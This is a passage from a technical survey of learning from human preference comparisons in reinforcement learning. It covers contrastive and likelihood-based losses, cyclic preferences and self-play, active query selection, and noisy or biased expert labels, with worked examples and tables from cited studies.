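In maximum-entropy control, the agent earns a bonus for keeping its actions varied, and a constant α sets the size of the bonus. The best policy is then no longer to take the best action every time. It chooses each action with a probability that rises with its value:

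$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q^*(s,a)/\alpha}}{\sum_b e^{Q^*(s,b)/\alpha}}$$

The best achievable value of the state, including the bonus, is V\*(s) = α log Σ e^{Q\*(s,b)/α}. The sum in the denominator is therefore e^{V\*(s)/α}, and taking logarithms gives

$$Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

The advantage of an action is its regret with the sign reversed. It equals α times the logarithm of the probability that the best policy gives to the action.

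Suppose a junction has two open streets with values of 45 and 43, and α is 1. The best policy takes the first street 88% of the time and the second 12% of the time. The logarithms of these probabilities are −0.13 and −2.13, which differ by 2. Without the bonus, the advantages would be 0 and −2, which also differ by 2.

Hejna and colleagues put this expression into the regret model, and the reward disappears:

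$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha\left(\sum_{\sigma_1} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) \,-\, \sum_{\sigma_2} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right)}}$$

(The original also discounts later steps.) Training adjusts the policy to make this probability high for the expert's answers, without learning a reward or using reinforcement learning afterwards.

### A two-step example

Suppose the expert prefers one two-move segment to another. The current policy gives the moves in the preferred segment probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, and those in the rejected segment 0.3 and 0.4. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so with α at 1 the segments score 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The predicted chance that the expert prefers the first segment is therefore 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.12), or about 71%.

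| Policy | Chosen segment | Rejected segment | Predicted chance of the answer | Loss | Loss with λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 71% | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| After some training | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.46 |
| One that avoids both segments | 0.06 × 0.05 = 0.003 | 0.03 × 0.04 = 0.0012 | 71% | 0.34 | 2.53 |

The action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy can't raise all of them together. This removes the undetectable constant in a learned reward that can make a vehicle drive in circles.

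The policy in the last row of the table almost never takes any of these moves, yet it fits the answer as well as the original policy because only the ratio counts. It spends more than 90% of its time on actions that the expert has not seen. With a limited number of answers, many such policies fit equally well. To address this problem, Hejna and colleagues multiply the rejected segment's sum of logarithms by a number λ between 0 and 1. The last column shows that with λ at 0.5, the policy that avoids both segments has by far the largest loss.

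*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on a variant that compares the policy with a fixed reference policy. Direct preference optimisation, a common way to train language models, is the special case of this variant in which each segment is a single step and both segments in a pair start from the same state.

### How well contrastive learning works

Hejna and colleagues tested their method, contrastive learning, on six simulated robot-arm tasks, using recordings of policies that succeeded about half the time. The main alternative learned a reward model from the same comparisons and then trained a policy on it offline. With measurements of the robot's state and 10,000 comparisons, contrastive learning did better than the other methods on five of the six tasks. With camera images and the same number of comparisons, it roughly matched the reward-model method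 on most tasks. Because it trained one network instead of several, training on images took 10.2 hours instead of 16.5 and used 2.1 million parameters instead of 9.6 million.

The method's lead was larger when a program labelled every possible pair of segments. For 2,500 segments, that takes about 3.1 million comparisons, so it is realistic only if an expert ranks the segments or a model fills in the labels. The program's labels were also based on regret, which is how the method assumes people choose.

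Another experiment used 100 or 500 human answers per dataset, which Kim and colleagues had collected for *Preference Transformer*. The table shows the trained agents' average scores.

| Dataset | Human answers | Ordinary reward model | Preference Transformer | Contrastive learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot, partly expert recordings | 100 | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walking robot, mixed recordings | 500 | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
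| Hopping robot, partly expert recordings | 100 | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopping robot, mixed recordings | 500 | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

Contrastive learning clearly led on one dataset and was far behind on another. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the answers in the second dataset didn't follow regret, because a single person gave them according to rules planned in advance. That is plausible, but it is also a reason for caution, since the method assumes that people's answers follow regret and can't check whether they will.

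A few hundred answers were also too few to train the policy on directly, so the researchers first trained a model to predict which of two whole segments the person would prefer, then used its predictions to label many more pairs. Like a reward model, this model extends a few human answers to behaviour that nobody has judged, but it does not give rewards to single steps.

### Scoring a run by its likelihood

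Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, arrive at almost the same loss by a different route. They score a run by its likelihood under the policy, the product of the probabilities of all its actions:

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{\pi(\tau_1)^\alpha}{\pi(\tau_1)^\alpha + \pi(\tau_2)^\alpha}$$

Without discounting, this is the contrastive formula. Khorasani and colleagues define the probability of a preference this way, without assuming that a hidden reward produced it. They need such an assumption only to prove that the loss leads to the best maximum-entropy policy when the expert compares single actions.

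Their method can also use numerical rewards when these exist. It compares the action the agent chose in a remembered state with the action it chose in the most similar other state, and labels the one with the higher estimated long-term value as preferred. On six control tasks, agents trained with these labels matched or outperformed a standard algorithm that learned from the rewards. In a grid world with random outcomes and partly artificial preferences, the method beat approaches that learn a reward model and came close to an agent that knew the true reward. Neither test used human judgements of the runs.

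The likelihood of the actions doesn't account for chance outcomes, which matter if the expert judges results. In the example of the road and the tunnel with random exits, an expert who judges the change in prospects nearly always prefers the tunnel when it leads to the near exit and almost never when it leads to the far one. The tunnel therefore wins about 48% of all comparisons, although entering it is the worse decision. With α at 1, a policy trained on these one-move comparisons will choose the tunnel nearly as often as the road. If the expert had judged by regret, the policy would choose the tunnel 12% of the time.

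### Asking many people about the same pair

*SP3O* measures the strength of each preference by the share of evaluators who agree. Its choice model assumes that people judge a segment by the rewards within it plus the rewards they expect afterwards if the agent keeps behaving as it does now. Unlike the regret model, it doesn't require them to know what perfect behaviour looks like.

The algorithm shows each pair to M evaluators. If a share p of them prefers the first segment, it reverses the Bradley–Terry formula to estimate how much better that segment is:

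$$D = \log \frac{p}{1 - p}$$

If 35 of 50 evaluators choose the first segment, D is 0.85. If 40 choose it, D is 1.39, and with an even split D is 0. If all 50 choose it, D is infinite, so a practical version has to limit D.

The algorithm then changes the policy by gradient steps. Leaving out a similar factor for the second segment, it tries to increase the average over all pairs of

$$D \times \prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

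where the product runs over the first segment's actions. If D is positive, these actions become more likely, and if it is negative, less likely. A large D has a stronger effect than a small one. The algorithm also limits how far each ratio can move from 1, because the evaluators judged the old policy's behaviour and their answers become less relevant as the policy changes. The method works when outcomes depend on chance and when segments start in different states, which many other direct methods don't allow.

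In tests on three simulated robots, *SP3O* did better at the longest run length than three other methods without a reward model, if one picks the best of its three segment lengths. But it needs a huge number of answers. With runs of 1,000 steps and segments of 50, it needs 900 pairs per update to match the viewing time of the other methods. At 50 answers per pair and 100 updates, that makes 4.5 million answers, all supplied by a program, whereas Christiano and colleagues' robots learned from 700. The paper acknowledges the problem and suggests replacing people with rules, AI feedback or a learned preference model. It adds that a learned model could bring back some of the problems of reward models.

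### When preferences go round in a circle

Suppose three depot managers rank three routes. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A and the third C, A, B. Each manager is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No score can represent these majorities, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C and C higher than A.

A reward model trained on all three managers' answers will give the routes roughly equal scores. Small errors will put one route slightly ahead, and an agent that maximises the score will then take that route every time. If that route is A, two of the three managers would have preferred C every time.

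Preferences can form a cycle even when a single expert always prefers the higher return. Suppose delays make the returns of three vehicles vary, and each vehicle's return is equally likely to be any of the three values in its row.

| Vehicle | Possible returns | Average | Beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32, 34, 39 | 35 | Vehicle 2 in 5 of 9 pairings |
| 2 | 31, 36, 38 | 35 | Vehicle 3 in 5 of 9 pairings |
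| 3 | 33, 35, 37 | 35 | Vehicle 1 in 5 of 9 pairings |

Busa-Fekete and colleagues knew that such cycles could arise in their ranking, so they ordered policies by how many rivals each one beats, which produces a tie in a perfect cycle. They also proved that, under fairly mild conditions, there is always a randomised policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. A randomised policy picks one of several policies at random before each run. For the three managers, this policy takes each route a third of the time. Against a rival that always takes C, it wins a third of the comparisons when it draws A, two thirds when it draws B and half when it draws C, which averages to half.

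Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found a simple way to look for such a policy by solving a game in which two policies each try to produce the preferred run. Training two opponents against each other tends to be unstable, but Swamy and colleagues proved that one policy can play against itself because the game is symmetric. The agent produces a run, and a judge compares it with the agent's own last 10 to 100 runs. The reward is the number of wins minus losses, divided by the number of comparisons, so a run that wins 30 of 40 comparisons and loses the other 10 gets a reward of 0.5. The method divides this reward equally among the steps of the run and passes it to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

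If the vehicle mostly takes route A, runs on C win and earn more reward, so it moves towards C. Runs on B then start to win. The proof shows that the average of all the policies approaches the balanced mixture, but the latest policy may still be cycling between routes. In one experiment with a four-legged robot, the preferred direction always lay a little further round the circle, and the robot swept out full circles over the course of training. A user who keeps only the final policy could get a robot that always walks the same way.

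In a problem where a group preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, self-play found the right mixture of the three options almost exactly, while a reward model settled on one option. Self-play also did better on a task where the robot had to earn as much as possible early on but stay below a limit in the last quarter of the run. The reward model could not represent this rule because it scored every step by the current state and action alone. When a true reward determined the answers, self-play matched or beat the reward model. When some answers were wrong at random, self-play kept up on some tasks but did noticeably worse on others, where the reward model benefited from averaging out errors over many answers. A program gave all the answers, and both methods could query it throughout training, so the results don't show which would need less human effort.

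The source of the cycle determines whether the balanced mixture is the right goal. The mixture seems fair if the cycle comes from three managers whom the routes affect equally. If one expert's preferences form a cycle because they looked at speed one day and at the parcels the next, asking them again seems better than choosing routes at random. Because the method rewards frequent wins, it also favours the reckless vehicle that usually saves two points but sometimes hits a sheep.

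### What a reward model is still good for

The main advantage of a reward model is that it can score new behaviour without new answers from experts. *SP3O* and policy ranking need new answers for every round of new behaviour. Contrastive learning can reuse its answers, but the policy it learns is specific to the original street layout. If a street closes, a reward model that has learned the penalty for each move and the reward for arriving still applies, and the vehicle can practise with it until it finds another route. A directly trained policy still favours the closed street. McKinney and colleagues found that reward models can fail when a new agent learns from them, which makes this advantage smaller in practice.

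The need for exploration is another reason to use a reward model. In their experiments, Hejna and colleagues trained the policy only on recordings and used λ to keep it close to them. The policy could combine good decisions from different runs, but it could not try a manoeuvre that none of them contained. Khorasani and colleagues argue that direct preference optimisation limits exploration further, because its loss tends to produce policies that nearly always choose the same action. Their own method keeps the policy's actions varied. They also point out that comparing each run with a queue of earlier ones, as Swamy and colleagues do, can leave the agent learning from outdated comparisons.

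The main strength of direct methods is stability. Contrastive learning trains a single network on a fixed set of answers, as in ordinary supervised learning, so no reward changes while the agent learns and no second stage can exploit the reward's errors. It is attractive when many recordings and enough comparisons of them already exist, and when people judge decisions rather than luck. However, long segments need a lot of memory because the loss is computed over every step at once. When there are only a few hundred human answers and the agent must discover new behaviour, it is hard to avoid learning a model of the expert's preferences, whether that model scores single steps or whole segments.

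## Which pairs should the expert be asked to compare?

A simulated agent can produce many runs in the time an expert needs to compare two clips. An algorithm that learns from comparisons, with or without a reward model, can therefore choose which pairs to show the expert from a large supply. Researchers call this active learning. It can spare the expert many comparisons, but one of the most common rules for choosing pairs sometimes does worse than choosing at random.

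### What a random pair wastes

The answer to a two-way choice carries at most one bit of information, and it carries a full bit only when both answers are equally likely beforehand. If the algorithm is already 99% sure that the expert will prefer a finished delivery to a vehicle driving in circles, the answer carries 0.08 bits on average. Many random pairs are this predictable. Others show two clips so similar that the expert chooses nearly at random, so the answer also carries almost no information about the goal.

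Suppose the algorithm knows that each move costs 1 point, but only that a jolt on the cobbles costs between 0 and 8 points. If one route is three moves longer than another and avoids one jolt, the expert will prefer it only if a jolt costs more than 3 points. Each pair of routes tests one such value. When every pair tests the middle of the remaining range, ten answers narrow the range to 8/2¹⁰, or 0.008 points. When the pairs test values at random, ten answers leave a range of 1.3 points on average. (Both figures assume an expert who never errs.)

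### A good policy needs less than an accurate reward

Whether that precision is useful depends on the streets. Suppose the vehicle can take only the cobbled route (6 moves, 4 jolts) or the paved one (10 moves, no jolts). The choice then depends only on whether the penalty for a jolt is more than 1 point. The expert can answer that by comparing the two routes once, and nine more answers about the exact penalty can't change the decision.

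For this reason, Akrour and colleagues treated an accurate estimate of the expert's preferences only as a means to a competent policy. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what can happen when accuracy is the goal instead. Two actions end the run immediately, with unknown rewards between −1 and 1. Two others have a known immediate reward of 0 and lead to states with high returns. A rule that chooses pairs with uncertain rewards will have the expert compare the two actions that end the run, although a good agent would take neither.

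Choosing pairs only to improve the policy makes the reward model riskier to reuse. McKinney and colleagues found that new agents trained on a reused reward model can fail in situations that few labels cover.

### Comparing each new run with the best so far

Akrour and colleagues' algorithm shows the expert one new run at a time and asks whether it is better than the best run so far. In their 2011 version, the algorithm chose the new run by a rule of thumb that added its estimated score to a bonus for being unlike earlier runs. In APRIL, their 2012 version, they replaced this rule with the expected utility of selection, the expected worth of whichever run the expert prefers:

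$$\mathrm{EUS}(\mathbf u) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf w}\bigl[\max(\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf u,\ \mathbf w\cdot\mathbf u_{\text{best}})\bigr]$$

Here **u** lists the features of the new run, and the average is over all the weights **w** that fit the expert's answers so far.

Suppose the best run so far is worth 40 points, and two possible goals are equally likely. A safe new run is worth 42 points under either goal. A risky one is worth 50 under one goal and 10 under the other, for an average of 30, so a rule that always shows the run with the highest expected score would choose the safe run. The risky run nevertheless has a higher expected utility of selection, because the algorithm can keep the 40-point run if the expert rejects the new one. Its expected utility of selection is (50 + 40) / 2 = 45, compared with 42 for the safe run.

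This also gives the agent a reason to explore. The best-fitting weights give 0 to any kind of situation the agent has never visited, but other weights that fit the answers may give it a high value.

Averaging over all these weights is impractical when there are many features. APRIL instead fits the weights twice, once as if the expert had preferred the new run and once as if they had rejected it. It scores the new run with the first set of weights and the old run with the second. Each score counts for more if the imagined answer fits easily with the earlier answers. The exact criterion is guaranteed to choose near-optimal questions, but Akrour and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation loses this guarantee.

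In averages over 101 runs, APRIL caught up with inverse reinforcement learning after about 15 comparisons, both on the car that has to climb a hill and on the simulated cancer treatment. Inverse reinforcement learning needed about 7 rounds for the car and 2 for the treatment, but it started from an expert's demonstration. For APRIL, a program made the comparisons in place of an expert. It chose the run in which the car reached the top sooner or came closer to it, and the treatment with the lower sum of tumour size and toxicity after 12 months.

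The researchers didn't test a version with random questions on either problem, so these results don't show how much APRIL's choice of questions helped. In a test on artificial data, APRIL's rule did better than random choice, but random choice caught up as the number of features rose from 10 to 100.

### Disagreement and information gain

Christiano and colleagues chose pairs with a rule that works with deep networks. They trained three reward models, each on a different random resample of the expert's answers. For each batch of queries, they drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, used each model to predict the expert's choices, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

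Information gain is a related measure. If M equally credible models predict that the expert will choose the first clip with probabilities p₁ to p_M, and p̄ is the average, the expected gain is

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i} H(p_i), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The function H measures uncertainty in bits, from 0 when the answer is certain to 1 when both answers are equally likely. The first term of I is the algorithm's uncertainty about the answer. The second term is the uncertainty that would remain if the right model were known, because even then the expert might choose either clip.

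| Pair | Predictions of the three models | Average | Variance | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.107 | 0.35 bits |
| B | 0.52, 0.50, 0.48 | 0.5 | 0.0003 | 0.0008 bits |
| C | 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.027 | 0.08 bits |
| D | 0.3, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.019 | 0.14 bits |

Pairs A and B have the same average prediction, so a rule based only on how close that average is to an even chance would rate them equally. But suppose the expert chooses the first clip. With pair A, the credibility of the three models changes from a third each to 60%, 33% and 7%. With pair B, it changes only to 35%, 33% and 32%, because all three models predict a nearly even chance and the expert's answer does little to distinguish them.

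Disagreement, measured by the variance, is also higher for A than for B. The predictions vary more for C than for D, but D has the higher information gain. Two of the models give the first clip in D almost no chance of being chosen, so if the expert chooses it, the algorithm can practically rule both out.

Christiano and colleagues found that, on some tasks, choosing pairs by disagreement led to worse performance than choosing at random. They called their rule a crude approximation and thought it would be better to choose pairs by the expected value of an answer, as in APRIL. A program gave the labels in this test, so human confusion about the selected clips can't explain the result. Perhaps three models trained on largely the same answers disagree mostly about odd clips that have little to do with the task. Selecting many pairs at once can also produce near-duplicates, since the pairs with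 the most disagreement may all involve the same issue.

### Questions the expert can answer

A pair can also be a poor choice because a human expert can't decide between the two clips. An algorithm that selects pairs whose answers it can't predict will tend to choose these, because an undecided expert's answers are unpredictable. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) proposes selecting queries by information gain, which penalises questions the expert would find hard. The best query is then one that the expert can answer confidently but the algorithm can't predict. In simulations and a user study, this method produced easier questions and learned the reward faster. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) extends active selection to sliders, rankings and batches of queries.

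The formula accounts for a question's difficulty only through the choice model, which assumes that a large gap in score makes the decision easy. An expert may still struggle with such a pair. If the reward models disagree strongly about how bad a jolt is, some may predict a confident choice of the cobbled route and others a confident choice of the paved one. That pair would have a high information gain, even though an expert who values both speed and smoothness can't rank the two routes.

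### Staying close to what the agent does now

The expert may also have to compare clips of behaviour that the agent no longer shows. Early in training, for example, the reward models' predictions may differ for clips in which the vehicle pushes against a house. If these clips stay in the pool after the vehicle has stopped doing this, the algorithm may keep selecting them. One remedy is to draw candidate pairs mainly from recent runs.

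Christiano and colleagues' Pong experiment shows that the expert must be asked about new clips as the policy changes, but not how recent those clips should be. If the pool of clips is too narrow, a vehicle that always takes the same street produces pairs that look alike, and the expert can't say that another street is better.

### Choosing pairs from recordings

When the agent can learn only from recordings, the algorithm has to find useful questions among runs that already exist. Yang and colleagues select pairs by how much they reveal about the value of behaviour rather than its immediate reward. After each answer, they update two reward models and train a value function for each, which estimates how much the agent can earn. The next query is the pair of recorded segments with the largest

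$$\bigl|\,(V_1(\tau_1) - V_2(\tau_1)) - (V_1(\tau_2) - V_2(\tau_2))\,\bigr|$$

If V₁ gives two segments values of 44 and 40, and V₂ gives them 39 and 41, the result is |5 − (−1)| = 6. V₁ values the first segment more and V₂ values the second more, so the expert's answer will support one function over the other. If V₂ instead gives values of 34 and 30, the result is 0. The functions differ by 10 points on each segment, but both value the first segment 4 points higher than the second, so the expert's answer can't support one function over the other.

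Yang and colleagues tested this with only ten queries per task, answered by a program. On seven simulated robot-arm tasks, agents averaged a score of 83 with pairs chosen by this rule, 58 with random pairs and 57 with pairs chosen by disagreement about reward. The rest of the training was the same, so the difference comes from the choice of pairs. Choosing by disagreement about reward did better than random choice on three tasks and worse on four, which fits Christiano and colleagues' mixed experience. The computing took about an hour per task, much longer than a person needs to answer ten queries.

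Fifteen people with gaming experience also each gave 50 answers per game on five Atari games. The method scored higher on all five than the four methods it was compared with. On Breakout, for example, it scored 257 and the next best scored 154. These results suggest that the method works with human answers, but they don't show how much the choice of pairs contributed, because the method also gives later rewards less weight wherever the value functions disagree.

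The paper also proves that the policy approaches the best one as the number of recordings and answers grows. The error from preferences shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so halving it takes four times as many answers. The proof assumes that people follow the choice model, that the sets of functions the algorithm searches include the right ones, and that the recordings cover the behaviour of the best policy. If the algorithm can compare only recorded runs, there is another error term that more recordings can reduce but more answers can't. The proof applies to an algorithm that considers every reward function consistent with the answers, whereas the tested version uses two networks.

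### Asking about simulated runs

The recordings may contain no pair that tests the decision that matters. For example, if every recorded vehicle took the paved route, comparing recordings can't reveal whether the expert would prefer the cobbled one. In *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024) therefore use the recordings to learn a model of how the environment responds to actions, then ask the expert to compare runs simulated with this model.

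One algorithm trains several reward models and finds the best policy for each. Any of these policies might be optimal, so the algorithm simulates runs only from them and selects the pair on which the reward models disagree most about the expert's choice. It also penalises actions whose results it can't predict well, since an answer about an unrealistic run would be wasted.

The table shows how many answers each method needed to get within 20 points of the best policy on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged over six experiments.

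| Task | Random recorded pairs | Recorded pairs with most disagreement | Simulated pairs | New runs in the real environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small illustrative problem | 32 | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Grid | 105 | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Four connected rooms | 92 | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| Running robot | 108 | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Sepsis treatment | Not reached | 642 | 225 | 75 |

Learning from simulated pairs always took fewer answers than learning from recorded ones. New runs in the real environment took fewer still, except on the smallest problem, where they tied with simulated pairs. Choosing pairs on which the reward models disagreed also worked better here than choosing at random, unlike in Yang and colleagues' tests. This may be because reward models' disagreements are more meaningful when the models are trained on dozens of answers rather than ten.

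All five tasks are simulations with a known reward, so a program can answer the queries. A doctor might find it much harder to judge an invented patient history. But Pace and colleagues point out that invented histories could be useful in medicine, where access to real patients' data is restricted.

Their guarantee assumes that answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, that rewards have a known limit, that the algorithm's models can represent the true reward and environment, and that the recordings cover the best policy. When queries come from recorded runs, the bound has an extra factor that grows if the recordings cover the important comparisons poorly. Simulated queries remove this factor. They can't make up for a bad model of the environment, though. If ε is the acceptable loss of return and ε_T is the loss that errors in the environment model already cause, the number of answers grows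 in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{(\varepsilon - \varepsilon_T)^2}$$

If the acceptable loss is 20 points and the loss due to the environment model rises from 10 to 15 points, the expert must answer four times as many questions.

### Planning behaviour that is worth asking about

An agent that can still act in its environment can plan informative runs instead of waiting for them, as in *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). At each step, the algorithm simulates many possible sequences of actions and scores each by its expected reward plus bonuses for uncertainty about the reward, the result of the actions and the value of the final state. The agent takes the first action of the highest-scoring sequence, then plans again. For example, a delivery vehicle would visit an unfamiliar street that might be good, but not one that the models all predicted would be bad.

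When selecting pairs from the resulting runs, the algorithm likewise favours segments whose predicted reward is both high and uncertain. It ranks pairs from all stored experience instead of a small random sample. Once the budget of answers runs out, the agent stops this planning and follows its learned policy.

On ten simulated robot-arm tasks, with a program comparing the pairs by their true reward in place of an expert, the full method averaged a 76% success rate over the whole of training. A version without the planning bonuses or the special choice of pairs averaged 63%. Restoring only the planning bonuses raised this to 69%, so the choice of pairs also mattered. Removing the bonus for uncertainty about the reward hardly changed the full method's result (75.5% instead of 76.1%), while removing the bonus for uncertainty about the results of actions lowered it to 70%. Much of the benefit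 of the planning may therefore have come from learning how the robot arm works rather than from producing better questions. The researchers tested most of the reduced versions with only five runs per task.

Nabail and colleagues prove that the average shortfall per episode tends to zero as the agent gains experience. The proof requires smooth dynamics, a planner that always finds the best plan, errors in the value function that shrink over time, and statistical models with accurate uncertainty estimates. The experiments used neural networks, whose uncertainty estimates aren't guaranteed to be accurate. The researchers acknowledge that the theory also barely addresses the errors from learning through comparisons.

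### Sampling two possible goals

A simpler way to find questions that matter for the policy is to sample plausible goals at random and compare the policies that are best for them. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) keeps a probability distribution over possible rewards and another over how the environment works. Before each query, the algorithm twice draws a reward and an environment model from these distributions and computes the best policy for each draw. The agent makes one run with each policy, the expert compares the runs, and the algorithm updates the distributions.

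Suppose the two guesses for the penalty per jolt are 0.5 points and 2 points. The vehicle with the lower penalty takes the cobbled route and the other takes the paved one, so the expert compares the two options the algorithm has to choose between. If the guesses are 3 and 6, both vehicles take the paved route. The comparison is then wasted, but because the routes match, the remaining uncertainty about jolts may no longer matter on this map.

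The algorithm can start from older comparisons made by a rater of limited competence, and two parameters, β and λ, describe that competence. A higher β, the inverse of the temperature in the choice model, means that the rater more consistently chooses the run that they themselves score higher. λ measures how closely the rater's idea of the goal matches the true one, so a rater with a high β and a low λ gives consistent answers about the wrong goal.

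The tested algorithm needs both numbers as input, so it can allow for a rater's known weaknesses but doesn't discover them itself. Agnihotri and colleagues describe a separate procedure for estimating the numbers and examine what happens when they are wrong. The experiments used simulated raters on two small control problems, one of them the car on the hill. The algorithm outperformed two earlier methods, and it did better when the older comparisons were more numerous or came from a more competent rater.

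The guarantee applies to tasks with finite numbers of states S and actions A, and runs of H steps. It also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the agent can reach every state, and that the rater is consistent enough. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the expected shortfall after K comparisons is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{S^2 A H^3}{K}}$$

For a 10 × 10 delivery grid with four actions and runs of ten moves, this bound is √(40,000,000 / K). With rewards between 0 and 1 per move, no policy can fall short by more than 10 points, so the bound is uninformative until K passes 400,000. Good older comparisons lower it sharply. Even so, it is mainly useful for showing that the method eventually finds the best policy, not for predicting how many questions an expert will have to answer.

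Agnihotri and colleagues also applied the method to more than 500,000 human choices between pairs of generated images, treating the steps that produce an image as a trajectory. The resulting images had a higher estimated reward than those from one of the earlier methods, but this comparison did not use new human judgements.

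## What happens when the expert errs or cannot judge?

A well-chosen pair helps only if the expert judges it correctly. Wrong answers have four main causes. An expert may make random mistakes, such as pressing the wrong key or misjudging a close pair. They may have a bias, such as remembering the end of a clip best or favouring movements that look elegant. Several experts may disagree because they want different things. An expert may also judge carefully but lack important information, such as what happened behind the robot's arm. The resulting labels look alike in the data, but each cause needs a different remedy.

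### Why more answers cure slips but not biases

Suppose two delivery vehicles each make ten moves. One loses 3 points to a mishap on its first move, the other loses 2 points to a mishap on its last move, and the runs are otherwise equal. The run with the late mishap is better by 1 point. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an expert who counts every move equally picks that run 73% of the time.

Now suppose the expert gives each move 10% less weight than the move after it. The early mishap then counts as 3 × 0.9⁹ = 1.16 points, while the late one still counts as 2. This expert picks the better run 30% of the time. The table shows how often a majority vote picks the better run when several such experts answer independently.

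| Number of answers | Experts who count every move equally | Experts who favour the end of the clip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 30% |
| 3 | 82% | 22% |
| 9 | 93% | 10% |

Collecting more answers brings the majority closer to what a given kind of expert believes, whether or not the belief is right. A reward model averages over many different pairs in much the same way, so a larger dataset doesn't remove a bias that the experts share. Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random, but this doesn't correct for a shared bias either, because random answers favour neither side.

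### Simulated experts who make mistakes

Early tests of deep preference learning mostly used a program that never erred. To change this, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a set of simulated experts with different weaknesses. They score a segment of H steps by

$$f(\sigma) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r_t$$

and put the scores into the Bradley–Terry formula. A small β makes the answers more random, and a γ below 1 makes the expert shortsighted. (The biased expert above has a γ of 0.9.) Other versions gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, skipped pairs in which neither segment earned much, or called segments with similar returns equal.

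The researchers tested PEBBLE and an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both algorithms learned fairly efficiently from correct answers, but they often did poorly when the expert gave wrong answers 10% of the time or chose at random with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry model. Errors average out only if there are enough answers, and these tests allowed a fixed number. Label smoothing, which trains the model towards slightly less confident targets, didn't help.

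Skipped pairs and ties did no such damage. On the four-legged robot, they were even more useful than always choosing the correct trajectory. This is a good reason to let an unsure expert skip a pair or call it a tie instead of guessing.

### Filtering out wrong answers

An algorithm can try to find wrong labels. RIME, a method from 2024, keeps labels that agree well with the reward model's predictions and reverses some of those that disagree strongly. Suppose the model gives the first clip a 95% chance of being chosen. The loss, which measures the disagreement, is 0.05 if the expert chooses that clip and 3.0 if the expert chooses the other, so a wrong answer is easy to notice. If the model gives the first clip only a 55% chance, the losses are 0.60 and 0.80, and a wrong answer looks almost as plausible as a right one.

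RIME worked well with up to 30% wrong labels when the errors were randomly distributed across pairs. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) tested it with errors that depend on what the clips show. The table gives the average return of a simulated running robot.

| Pairs with wrong labels | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
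|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| Similar movements | 585 | 568 | 381 | 270 |
| Similar predicted returns | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |
| Both kinds of similarity | 562 | 508 | 295 | 0 |

These are averages of five runs, and the differences at 10% and 20% are small compared with the variation between runs. At 40%, the robot learned almost nothing when the errors were on pairs with similar predicted returns. On a two-legged walking robot, the same errors did no more harm than random ones, so the pattern depends on the task.

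Li and colleagues also compared RIME with three methods that have no filter, including PEBBLE, and stress that RIME was often not the best. It came first in 6% of cases with the running robot, 37% with the two-legged robot and 44% with a four-legged one. Four equally good methods would each come first 25% of the time, so by that standard the filter seems to have helped on two of the three tasks. SURF, which often did worst, uses its own reward model to label extra pairs, which can multiply the expert's errors.

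Other filters need extra information. TREND (2025) trains three reward models, each of which selects the labels it fits best to train the others. According to Li and colleagues, it tolerates up to 40% random errors but also needs demonstrations. When several experts give answers, an algorithm can also compare the experts and then trust, ignore or reverse each one's answers, as the title of *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) suggests. An expert who is wrong 90% of the time is as informative as one who is right 90% of the time, provided the algorithm knows to reverse the answers, but one who is right half the time adds no information.

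### Do people err like the simulations?

The 10% error rate that Lee and colleagues simulated seems realistic for random slips. In Lyu and colleagues' test, people with the plain interface gave the same answer to 79% of repeated pairs. If each answer had the same independent probability ε of being a slip, two answers would agree with probability (1 − ε)² + ε², so 79% agreement corresponds to a slip rate of about 12%. But this calculation doesn't measure bias, because a biased person may give the same wrong answer twice.

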